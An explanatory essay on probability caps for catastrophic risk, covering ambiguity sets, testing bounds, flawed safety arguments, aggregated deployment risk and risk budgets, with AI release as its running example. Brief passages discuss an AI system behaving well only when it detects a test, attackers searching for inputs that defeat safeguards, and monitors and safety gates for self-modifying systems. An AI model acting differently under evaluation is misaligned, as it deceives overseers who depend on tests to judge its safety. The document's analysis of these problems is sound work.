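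A developer is considering a release with a benefit of 70 and asks two experts how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. An optimist answers 0.02% and a pessimist 0.5%. The evidence does not show which of them is right. A cap of 0.10% could mean any of the following:

- Average: the weighted average of the estimates must be at most 0.10%.
- Worst case: every estimate that the evidence leaves open must be at most 0.10%.
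- Confidence: the developer must be at least 95% sure, or 80%, that the true risk is at most 0.10%.

The verdict depends on the reading and on how much weight the developer gives the pessimist.

| Weight on the pessimist | Average risk | Average reading | Worst-case reading | 95% confidence | 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.034% | Release | Hold | Release | Release |
| 10% | 0.068% | Release | Hold | Hold | Release |
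| 20% | 0.116% | Hold | Hold | Hold | Release |
| 50% | 0.260% | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |

If the cap applies to the average of the estimates, the release passes as long as the pessimist's weight is at most one in six. The result also depends on the method of averaging. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.26%, which exceeds the cap, but the geometric average (the square root of the product) is exactly 0.10%, which meets it.

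The confidence reading does not account for how high the risk is if the pessimist is right. If the pessimist's estimate were 50% instead of 0.5%, a developer who gave it a weight of 3% would still be 97% sure that the risk was under the cap, although the average risk would be about 1.5%. Under the worst-case reading, one eccentric expert can veto a release, however little anyone trusts them.

The average reading is natural for somebody who thinks a person's uncertainty can always be expressed as a single probability. On that view, a 10% chance of a 0.5% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.02% risk amount to a 0.068% risk. But the 10% weight usually has no better basis than the risk estimates it is supposed to combine.

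### Guarding against every distribution in a set

Operations researchers have developed the worst-case reading in most detail. They call it a distributionally robust chance constraint. The planner begins with a nominal distribution, which is the best single estimate, and then defines an ambiguity set, D, containing every distribution that the evidence leaves open. For each decision, the planner finds the distribution in D that makes catastrophe most likely and requires even that probability to be under the cap:

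maximize b(x), subject to P(catastrophe given x) ≤ α for every P in D.

*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) presents requiring the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a set as the prudent response when nobody knows the true distribution. The set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so the planner can't check them one by one and needs a formula for the worst case.

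One simple formula uses total variation, which measures the distance between two distributions by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose D contains every distribution within a distance d of the nominal one. No distribution in D can then make catastrophe more likely than p + d, where p is the nominal risk, and some distribution reaches that figure. The robust constraint therefore becomes

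p + d ≤ α, or p ≤ α − d.

This is an ordinary chance constraint with a lower cap. The table shows how the developer's choice among the original four options changes as the set grows.

| Size of the set, d (percentage points) | Cap on the nominal risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | Staged |
| 0.01 | 0.09% | Staged |
| 0.02 | 0.08% | Limited |
| 0.06 | 0.04% | Hold |
| 0.10 | 0% | None |

At a d of 0.10, even Hold fails the robust constraint, and so would any other option that carried some risk, because the developer's uncertainty about the probabilities is as large as the cap.

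The same simplification works for φ-divergences, a wider family of distances that includes total variation. According to *Decomposition Algorithm for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric* (2017), Jiang and Guan showed that a robust chance constraint built on any of them is equivalent to an ordinary one under some nominal distribution. When harms vary in size and the planner wants the worst-case average loss, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the problem still reduces to a finite convex program, provided the nominal distribution is discrete. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) calls the lowered cap a perturbed risk level and proposes a distance designed for constraints whose permitted risk is already low. Subtracting a fixed d is harsh for such constraints. If the developer instead assumed that the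 true risk could be at most twice the nominal one, the cap on the nominal risk would fall to 0.05%, and no larger multiple would reduce it to zero.

A few facts about the distribution, such as its mean and variance, can also define a set. In the earlier oil-depot example, the company needed a stock of 130.9 thousand barrels for 99.9% reliability if demand followed a bell curve. If it trusts only the mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 10, Cantelli's inequality gives a worst-case requirement of about 416 thousand barrels. The worst distribution puts demand just below 100 in 99.9% of winters and at 416 in the rest. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* notes that the worst case for such a set always moves probability away from the mean.

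More data would not help this company, because it already knows the mean and variance exactly. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) describes this as a general weakness of sets of distributions defined by such summary figures. It instead uses all distributions within some distance of the observed data, where distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. A planner can shrink that set as observations accumulate.

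### How many clean trials a cap requires

Testing can narrow the range of possible risks. If an ordinary failure has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a p of 0.10%, this chance falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995, so about 3,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.10% on the failure rate. In general, the bound is roughly 3/n. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4,740 trials for the same bound. Testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years, to show that a system meets aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

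The 95% means that a system whose risk is 0.10% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this system's risk is under 0.10%, which also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before testing. If the developer is certain that one of the two experts is exactly right and gives them equal weight, only 335 clean trials are needed to bring the average risk below the cap. The worst-case reading, taken strictly, never permits the release, because no finite number of clean trials makes the pessimist's estimate impossible. Someone has to choose a confidence level to determine when an estimate is unlikely enough to drop from the set.

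A record without failures also doesn't guarantee a small margin of error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives a formula for the number of trials n needed to estimate a failure rate p to within a margin d. At 95% confidence, it amounts to n = 3.84 × p/d². A developer would need about 346,000 trials to estimate Staged's 0.09% to within 0.01 percentage points.

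These figures assume that the developer fixed the number of trials in advance. If it restarts the test after each failed attempt, a system with a risk of exactly 0.10% has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stays valid however often the developer looks at the results. An imaginary gambler bets that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is below some level, gains money after each session without one and loses money when one appears. The developer can stop testing once the gambler has enough money.

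Li and colleagues tried this on records of about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing an unseen kind of failure took 3,045 sessions on average. This is about as many trials as the earlier calculation needed for a limit a hundred times lower, because new kinds of failure kept appearing. Using an automated judge cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable human label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

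These calculations are hard to apply to catastrophes. No one can run 3,000 trials that risk human extinction and count the failures, so developers test for warning signs or in simulation, and must then estimate how often a warning sign would lead to a catastrophe. The trials also have to be independent. If a developer runs 30 near-copies of each of 100 tasks, and the copies always succeed or fail together, it has only 100 independent trials and a bound of about 3%.

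A third assumption is that the tests resemble actual use. The method of Li and colleagues can correct for a difference, but only if the developer knows how much more or less common each task will be after release. Attackers make this especially difficult because they search for failures instead of sampling at random. If 0.10% of inputs defeat a safeguard, an attacker who tries a thousand random inputs has a 63% chance of success, and a skilled one will do better. An AI system may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it always behaved well in tests and badly after release, it would pass any number of trials.

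Li and colleagues acknowledge that no improvement in method would let sampling bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

### When the analysis may be wrong

For such events, analysts have to rely on an argument, such as a physical model or a calculation of how several safeguards could fail together. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument only gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

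P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

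Their closest example is the safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. It put the risk of a particular planet-destroying event below two in a billion a year, partly because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, since nobody could have observed a world in which the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year. The flaw was real but harmless, so the case shows both that safety arguments can fail and that P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe when the argument is flawed, can be very small.

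The same correction can put Staged over the developer's cap. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis of Staged is flawed, Staged meets the cap only if the risk given a flaw is below about 1.1%. If the risk given a flaw is 5%, the total risk is 0.139%, which exceeds the cap.

Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that a flaw would lead to catastrophe. Under the worst-case reading, the developer would have to assume that it would, so the chance of a flaw becomes the upper limit on the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider and suggests that the chance of an error in its safety assessment might be one in 10 or one in 100. These figures are based partly on a finding that about a tenth of sampled results in two leading journals contained statistical errors. Most of those were rounding or transcription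 errors, so one in 10 seems far too high for flaws that would overturn a conclusion. But even a chance of one in 500, or 0.2%, would exceed a cap of 0.10%.

Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Physicists used a version of this approach to argue that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. They argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. They also argued that black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar ones produced by cosmic rays would have detectable effects. Finally, they argued that the survival of dense stars rules out fast-growing black holes.

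Extra uncertainty is more likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion than lower it, since almost any other value would be higher. A reasonable objection to the argument is that it seems to prohibit everything, as no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for expected value, which compares options, but a cap applies to each option separately, so the risks do not cancel. A regulator who set a cap of one in a trillion could never be confident that any action met it.

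### What ambiguity does to the rivals

Expected value sometimes favors the same choice even when experts disagree about probabilities. If the catastrophe loss L is 10,000, the release is worth 68 on the optimist's estimate and 20 on the pessimist's, while Hold, at a risk of 0.01%, is worth −1. The developer should release on either estimate. If L is 50,000, the release is worth 60 on the optimist's estimate and −180 on the pessimist's, while Hold is worth −5. The developer then has to weight the two estimates, and should release if the pessimist's weight is below about 27%.

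Decision theorists have proposed rules for people who decline to choose weights. Under Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), a person picks the option whose lowest expected value across the set of distributions is highest. Under this rule, the developer would hold with L at 50,000 and release with L at 10,000, even though the release fails the worst-case reading of the cap. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. With L at 50,000, it allows both holding and releasing, so it doesn't help the developer choose.

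Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a rule that applies E-admissibility first and then uses Γ-maximin to choose among the remaining options. This puts trade-offs before precaution, reversing the order in Bartha and DesRoches's lexical model. Stewart notes that people who put precaution first may prefer the lexical order, and that others may object to any strict ordering of the two.

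Lexical priority fares worse under ambiguity. Suppose the pessimist puts the risk of Hold at 0.6% and the optimist puts it at 0.01%. Hold is then safer than the release on the optimist's estimates (0.01% against 0.02%) but more dangerous on the pessimist's (0.6% against 0.5%). Without weights, the lexical developer cannot rank the two options. With weights, it releases if the pessimist's weight is above one in 11 and holds if it is below. Raising that weight from 9.0% to 9.2% therefore changes the decision from Hold to release, although nobody can justify the weight even to the nearest ten percentage points.

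### Impossibility results for precaution

Defenders of the precautionary principle often say it is meant for cases like this, where probabilities are missing or disputed. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of the principle are inconsistent with other reasonable conditions on choice, and Stewart extends Peterson's results to these cases.

Peterson's first result is that a strict version of the precautionary principle conflicts with the condition that, other things being equal, making a bad outcome less likely is an improvement. The strict version requires a person to avoid whichever act is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and to be indifferent if both are equally likely to. Suppose two policies each carry a 1% chance of disaster. Under policy X, a disaster kills a thousand people nine times out of ten and a million otherwise. Under policy Y, these proportions are reversed.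 The precautionary rule makes the policies equally acceptable, but the other condition allows only X.

A defender can easily escape this contradiction by dropping the clause about indifference, as Stewart acknowledges, or by counting the larger disaster as a worse catastrophe. The contradiction also doesn't arise when every catastrophe is equally bad, as in the release example.

The second result is harder to avoid. It uses a weaker precautionary condition. If two acts each have a non-negligible chance of causing a catastrophe, and one is sufficiently more likely to cause one than the other, the riskier act is unacceptable in a choice between the two. The opposing condition allows some trade-offs. Stewart's version requires only that the riskier act be acceptable in at least one pair of such acts with the same possible outcomes.

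Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson assumed people could compare the likelihood of any two events and the value of any two outcomes, which they often can't when precaution matters most. Daniel Steel objected that nobody can say, without being arbitrary, how much extra benefit exactly offsets an extra chance of catastrophe. Stewart's proof requires neither these comparisons nor an exact trade-off. It relies only on which options are acceptable in each choice, and it allows for events whose likelihoods can't be compared, as when people represent their uncertainty by a set of probability distributions.

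However, the contradiction is nearly explicit in Stewart's version, because its second condition makes an exception that the first rules out. A believer in lexical priority will reject the exception. Roumasset's version of the cap can also satisfy the precautionary condition if "negligible" means at or below the cap, because that version allows trade-offs only in that range.

### Information and sets of probabilities

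When a person has a set of distributions, a test also has no single value. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* distinguishes the range of values a test has across those distributions from its value to someone who follows a particular rule, such as Γ-maximin. Its main example compares standard care with a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Under the reference distribution, the treatment is better by about £150 per patient, and perfect information would be worth about £329. The paper builds the whole set from 12 combinations of evidence and assumptions. Across that set, perfect information is worth between £84 and £514, and standard care is sometimes the better choice. For someone who follows Γ-maximin, perfect information is worth about £189.

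The Γ-maximin value of information can even lie outside the range of its values under individual probabilities. Suppose one treatment gains 1 if a patient has a certain gene and loses 1 otherwise, a second treatment does the reverse, and nothing is known about how common the gene is. Either treatment guarantees only −1, whereas testing for the gene first guarantees 1, so the test is worth 2, although it is worth at most 1 under any single probability.

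Under the worst-case reading of a cap, a developer can have a strong reason to test. The pessimist's estimate already blocks the release with a benefit of 70, so a test showing which expert was right could only help. If the pessimist's chance of being right is between 10% and 50%, the test adds an expected benefit of at least 35.

The worst-case reading can also make evidence harmful through what statisticians call dilation, in which learning something widens the range of probabilities. Suppose half of all control chips are faulty, a faulty chip carries a 0.12% risk of catastrophe and a sound one carries none. The risk with an untested chip is 0.06%, which is under the cap. The chip has a warning light, but nobody knows whether a lit light means faulty or sound, or how likely either is. Once the developer sees whether the light is on or off, the probability of a fault could be anything from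 0 to 100% in either case, so the worst-case risk is 0.12%, which is over the cap. The developer would therefore release without looking, but hold back after looking, whatever the light showed. Unlike the earlier trouble with tests, known from Blau's dilemma, which required a bad result, this problem arises with either result.

### The case against confident safety frameworks

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions each one triggers. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five of these, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. They found that none adequately allowed for tests that miss a dangerous capability, and none described how to assign probabilities to the risks. Anthropic's framework left out highly persuasive AI on the grounds that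 the capability was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues object that poor understanding is not evidence of low risk.

An invented example shows why missed capabilities matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, the test misses it one time in ten and never raises a false alarm, and releasing a model with the capability carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. After a clean test, there is still a 2.4% chance that the model has the capability, so the risk of catastrophe from release is 0.12%, which is above the cap. A developer who treats the clean test as proof that the capability is absent would put this risk at zero.

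The companies have since revised their frameworks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed later versions in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and still found that many thresholds for cyberattacks rested on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is one input to an estimate of risk, because harm also depends on who uses the system and against what target.

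*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the excuse that any probability a company published would be a guess. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgment, and they have no alternative when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. Collman and colleagues agree that a rough number is better than none. They want developers to publish their estimates of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept, so that others can criticize these figures.

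The need to decide is a good reason to use rough estimates, but it does not favour releasing over holding. It is also a reason not to apply the worst-case reading too rigidly. If the pessimist puts the risk of holding at 0.6% and of releasing at 0.5%, both options fail the constraint, yet the developer must choose one.

Jackson and colleagues propose building estimates with Bayesian networks, which link causes to effects and attach a probability to each link. An analyst can combine test results with expert judgment and update the network as evidence arrives. Touzet and colleagues also want such estimates, but they found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine them with deterministic requirements, such as surviving the failure of any single component. Engineers can check these requirements without knowing p. Touzet and colleagues concede that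 developers can't yet offer strong guarantees of this kind for AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that engineers can inspect. They call for research into systems that developers could prove safe.

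## Many deployments under one cap

Even if a developer knew the exact risk of every deployment, capping the risk of each one would not limit their combined risk. Companies deploy a successful technology many times, in many products and countries, so the total risk can matter more than the risk of any single deployment.

### How the risks add up

Suppose that each deployment causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others. One deployment avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, so n deployments all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

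1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of deployments | Total risk at 0.10% each | Total risk at 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

If each deployment has a 0.10% risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe is more likely than not after 693 deployments. To keep the total risk for 100 deployments at 1%, the developer has to limit each one to about 0.01%. In the release example, Hold has that level of risk, and even Limited exceeds it.

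Deployments are seldom independent, but their total risk cannot exceed the sum of their separate risks (Boole's inequality). For 100 deployments at 0.10% each, the total is at most 10%. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, compare this bound with the true risk. The two are equal if no two failures can happen together. If N equally likely failures always happen together, the true risk is 1/N of the bound. For small independent risks, the bound is nearly exact. For example, 100 independent deployments at 0.01% each have a total risk of 0.995%, against a bound of 1%.

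Shared causes can change the total much more. For example, many products may run on one AI model, and a flaw in it could affect them all. The table shows the total risk for 100 products that each have a 0.10% risk.

| Source of each product's 0.10% risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A separate flaw in each product | 9.5% |
| Half from separate flaws, half from a flaw in the shared model that would cause a catastrophe in every product | 4.9% |
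| A 1% chance of a flaw in the shared model, which would give each product a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe | 1.0% |
| A flaw in the shared model that would cause a catastrophe in every product | 0.10% |

If catastrophes can happen more than once, the expected number is 0.1 in every row. Sharing a model makes a catastrophe less likely, but if one happened, several probably would. In the third row, a flaw would cause ten catastrophes on average. If a catastrophe is terminal, in Steel and Bartha's sense, only the probability matters and the shared model is safer. Otherwise, ten catastrophes at once could be much worse than ten spread over decades.

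When products share a cause of catastrophe, experience with some of them also provides evidence about the others. In the third row, if 20 products have run without a catastrophe, the probability of a flaw falls from 1% to about 0.12%, and the next product adds a risk of only about 0.012%. This holds only if a flaw would have become apparent by then.

Boole's inequality holds for the probabilities that apply when all the deployments go ahead, and these may differ from estimates made for each deployment alone. In an example from Huemer, a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. Adding the risks of each cut made alone would give a total of zero. Similarly, an AI system that finds flaws in software and another that writes attack code could be dangerous only when both are deployed.

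### Two permitted acts, one forbidden pair

Suppose the developer has two unrelated technologies, and a Staged release of each carries a 0.09% risk. Each release is within the 0.10% cap, but together they carry a risk of about 0.18%. If the cap also applies to pairs of releases, the developer may make either one but not both.

This is the paradox that led Huemer to reject probability thresholds. It violates a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong, under which if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. Because of the "whether or not" conditions, the principle applies to the two releases, which have no effect on each other, but not to the bomb, since cutting the red wire is appropriate only if the blue one stays intact.

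The same problem arises for duties to produce something valuable. Suppose supporting a possible artistic masterpiece takes priority over helping the poor only if the chance of success exceeds a threshold. A donor has $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000 to keep working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. If the donor considers each gift separately, the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the threshold, so if the donor considers the gifts together, the money should go to the artists.

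One reply is that the threshold covers sequences of acts, so the second release is permissible only if the first does not happen. Huemer objects that this would prohibit almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose courts may run at most a 1% risk of punishing an innocent person, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000. After a million convictions just under that limit, they have almost certainly punished somebody innocent.

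It is also unclear whose acts should count. If every jury's convictions count, the standard of proof has to rise each time any jury convicts. If only a jury's own convictions count, one jury might need 95% certainty of guilt while another needs 99% because it already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

These objections are strong for courts but weaker for catastrophes. Anyone who supports criminal trials accepts that some innocent people will be punished, so it makes little sense to put a small cap on the chance that this ever happens. It is reasonable, though, to put a small cap on the chance that humanity ever goes extinct, and to count everyone's contribution to that chance.

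A separate limit for each person doesn't avoid the paradox for such catastrophes. As Huemer points out, two acts that threaten the same person can together exceed that person's limit.

Tarsney uses a chain of cases to test his own reply, which applies the threshold only to single choices. Suppose an agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand agents may each do so, and it seems that one agent may do so a thousand times over a lifetime. The agent could also do it all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or one master button with the same effect. Next, suppose that only the master button exists. Then suppose it is certain that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent, and finally that the agent knows their names. The agent would then be killing ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist must prohibit.

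An absolutist therefore has to stop somewhere along the chain. Tarsney thinks the least bad place is the step that removes the separate buttons, because it turns a thousand choices into one. He rejects stopping at the lifetime step, which would forbid one person a risk that another may take, merely because the first has used up more of a "moral risk budget".

This removes the paradox for the developer by giving up any limit on total risk. The developer could then make a thousand releases at 0.10% risk each, with a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Tarsney is describing an individual's duties, whereas a regulator has less reason to worry about treating two companies alike than about how much risk the public already bears.

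### What counts as one decision

A cap on each decision also gives a developer a reason to divide its decisions. In the earlier example of a release to n thousand users, the risk was 0.001% × n and the benefit 10√n, so a cap of 0.10% limited the release to 100 thousand users. A developer that wants 400 thousand could make four releases, each to 100 thousand users in a different region. Each meets the cap, but the total risk is 0.40% and the total benefit is 200 instead of 100. The developer could as easily divide the release by month, customer or version.

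Tarsney suggests counting choices by what a person can control independently, so he treats shooting two skiers with one bullet as two choices if the marksman could also have shot them separately.

By this test, a developer that can launch separately in four regions makes four choices that each pass, while one that can only launch worldwide makes a single choice that fails. The second developer could therefore pass by building regional switches and then turning them all on, which would make nobody safer. Tarsney admits that he has no worked-out theory of how to count choices and that this may be fatal to his proposal.

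Aviation regulators avoid the problem by limiting risk per hour of flight. An airline gains nothing by calling one flight two, because the number of hours stays the same. But a limit on the rate does not limit the total risk either. If a failure has a one in a billion chance per flight-hour, a fleet that flies 50 million hours has about a 5% chance of having it. Limiting the total also requires limiting the hours.

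### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget is a total probability of catastrophe that a planner divides among several decisions or periods. Boole's inequality guarantees that the combined risk is within the budget if the risk of each decision is within its share. Control engineers routinely plan this way. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), for example, splits a single limit on the chance of breaking any constraint into limits that add up to it.

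The simplest approach is to divide the cap equally. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes this as generally conservative, and according to *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020), it is especially conservative when some of the failures always occur together.

Ono and colleagues explain the alternative with a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. It is better for the driver to go close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the route, and keep well away on the straight, where a narrow margin saves no time, than to leave the same margin everywhere.

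The same reasoning applies to products. Suppose a developer has a risk budget of 0.10% for two products, each with a risk of 0.001% per thousand users. Their benefits are 10√n and 20√n, where n is the number of users in thousands. An equal split gives each product 50 thousand users and a total benefit of 212. The best split gives the first 20 thousand users and the second 80 thousand, for a total of 224. Both products then have the same shadow price, about 112,000 per unit of probability, so the developer cannot gain by moving risk from one to the other.

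Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget for a deployed AI system. They measure risk as expected harm and divide the budget among the system's training data, hardware and model. A monitor with access only to the system's inputs and outputs estimates how much of the budget each part is using, and can restrict a part that seems to use too much. They aim to satisfy a chance constraint, which requires all three parts to stay within their limits over a set number of periods with high probability.

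So far this is a proposal. Banerjee and Raju prove that it would work only under conditions that include well-calibrated estimates and effective ways to intervene, and they acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which part is responsible. Separate limits can also be wasteful, because a system whose data risk is slightly over its limit would need correction even if its hardware risk were low enough to keep the total well within budget.

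### Annual limits, lifetime limits and spent budgets

A budget must also specify the period it covers. A limit of 0.10% a year allows about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. It renews each January, so a developer can use one year's budget for a release in December and the next year's for another a few weeks later.

A lifetime limit prevents this but is very strict in the release example. With a lifetime limit of 1%, the developer can make 11 Staged releases, which use 0.99%. One year of Hold would use the rest, and then no option would be permissible, since even Hold carries a risk. Holding for a century would use the entire 1% without any releases. A lifetime limit therefore needs a fallback, such as Roumasset's rule of choosing the safest option when none meets the limit, or it should cover only the risk that releases add to that of Hold.

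It is also unclear whether past risks should count against the cap. If the 11 releases are over and no catastrophe followed, a twelfth exposes people to the same 0.09% risk as the first did, so refusing it seems arbitrary to someone looking only at the future. But if the developer ignores past risks, it can start every release with a full risk budget. The same conflict arises over residual limits in plans made in stages.

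A reasonable compromise is to count a past release toward the cap for as long as it could still cause harm. A stolen AI model, for instance, might do damage years after its release. If releases could cause harm for about ten years, the developer could cap the total risk over any ten years at 1%. It could then make a Staged release every year, but the total risk over a century would still be 8.6%.

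### An unlimited future

The total risk of catastrophe over an unlimited future can be kept below 1, but only if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. Let p₁ be the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second year if no catastrophe has happened yet, and so on. The probability of never having a catastrophe is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. If every yearly risk is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

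| Risk in year n | Sum over all years | Eventual chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | Infinite | 100% |
| 0.10% / n | Infinite | 100% |
| 0.10% / n² | 0.164% | About 0.16% |
| 0.10%, then half the previous year's | 0.20% | About 0.20% |

In the second row, a catastrophe eventually happens even though the risk falls every year and the total is still only about 1.4% after a million years.

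*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) applies this condition to AI systems that modify themselves. A safety gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. Scrivens asks whether the chances of accepting an unsafe change can have a finite sum while those of accepting a safe one have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

For a gate that classifies changes by how safe they look, the answer is usually no. When some safe and unsafe changes look alike, a stricter standard also rejects more of the safe ones. Scrivens proves that if the chance of accepting an unsafe change falls in proportion to 1/nᵖ, for a fixed p > 1, the expected number of safe changes the gate ever accepts is finite. This result can fail for some sequences that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n).

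Even over a limited period, a cap on total risk can leave room for very few safe changes. Scrivens calculates that if the chances of accepting an unsafe change, summed over a million proposals, must not exceed 1, a classifier can accept about 87 safe changes. This assumes that safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on the gate's measure. Scrivens reports differences of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three systems from a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). With differences that small, the same formula gives one or two safe changes in a million proposals.

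Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts a change only if there is a proof that the change is safe, so it never accepts an unsafe one. A version tested on GPT-2, a small language model, accepted about 35% of safe changes, but its guarantee depended on an estimate of how sharply changes to the model could affect its behaviour. Such proofs need an exact definition of "safe", which developers lack for most catastrophes. A total of 1 is also far looser than a catastrophe cap, although accepting an unsafe change does not always cause a catastrophe.

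### How the rival rules handle repetition

Expected value avoids Huemer's paradox. If each of two releases is worth more than its expected loss, the two together are also worth more than their combined expected loss, because benefits and expected losses both add. For the same reason, splitting a release into parts doesn't change the verdict. As long as L is fixed, the same weight, L per unit of probability, applies to the risk in every decision.

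This needs a correction when a catastrophe would end all later benefits. A risk of p now then lowers expected value by p × (L + V), where V is the expected value of everything that would have followed. Suppose L is 10,000, future benefits are not discounted, and the developer repeats one option every year until a catastrophe happens. The average wait for a catastrophe is 1/p years.

| Option repeated every year | Average years until catastrophe | Total expected benefit | Benefit minus L |
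|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Limited | 2,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| Staged | 1,111 | 77,800 | 67,800 |
| Full | 333 | 33,300 | 23,300 |

Full had the highest expected value in a single decision, but Limited is best over an endless series, because a catastrophe then loses 10,000 plus a future worth 70,000. If the developer expects to make only 100 releases, the best plan is to choose Staged for the first 32 and Full for the last 68, when less of the future is at stake. That plan has a 21% chance of ending in catastrophe. Counting the lost future makes the developer more cautious when more releases lie ahead, but it doesn't cap the total risk.

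Lexical priority minimizes the total probability of catastrophe, so splitting a release does not affect it either. But it requires the developer to choose Hold every year unless a release would reduce later risks by more than it adds. For example, if releasing a defensive technology added 0.04 percentage points of risk this year but cut Hold's risk from 0.01% to 0.005% for the next century, the developer would have to release it.

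Over an unlimited future, if every option always carries at least a 0.01% annual risk of catastrophe, every plan eventually leads to catastrophe. In Shakerinava and colleagues' model, every plan then has a safety score of −1 and a benefit score of 0, so the developer has no reason to prefer Hold to Full.

### One limit for several developers

Ten developers that each make one Staged release a year create a combined annual risk of about 0.90%, although each stays within its own cap. If society wants to limit the combined risk to 0.10% and divides that allowance equally, each developer gets 0.01%, which permits only Hold. An eleventh developer would push the total over the limit even if it chose Hold. A society-wide limit may therefore have to restrict how many developers work on a technology, as well as what each one releases.

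Equal shares could also waste the budget. A regulator could give more to developers whose products offer more benefit per unit of risk, or let developers buy and sell their shares. Either method requires estimates that the regulator can trust, since each developer gains by understating its risk. Allowing releases in order of application would encourage developers to race for the remaining budget.

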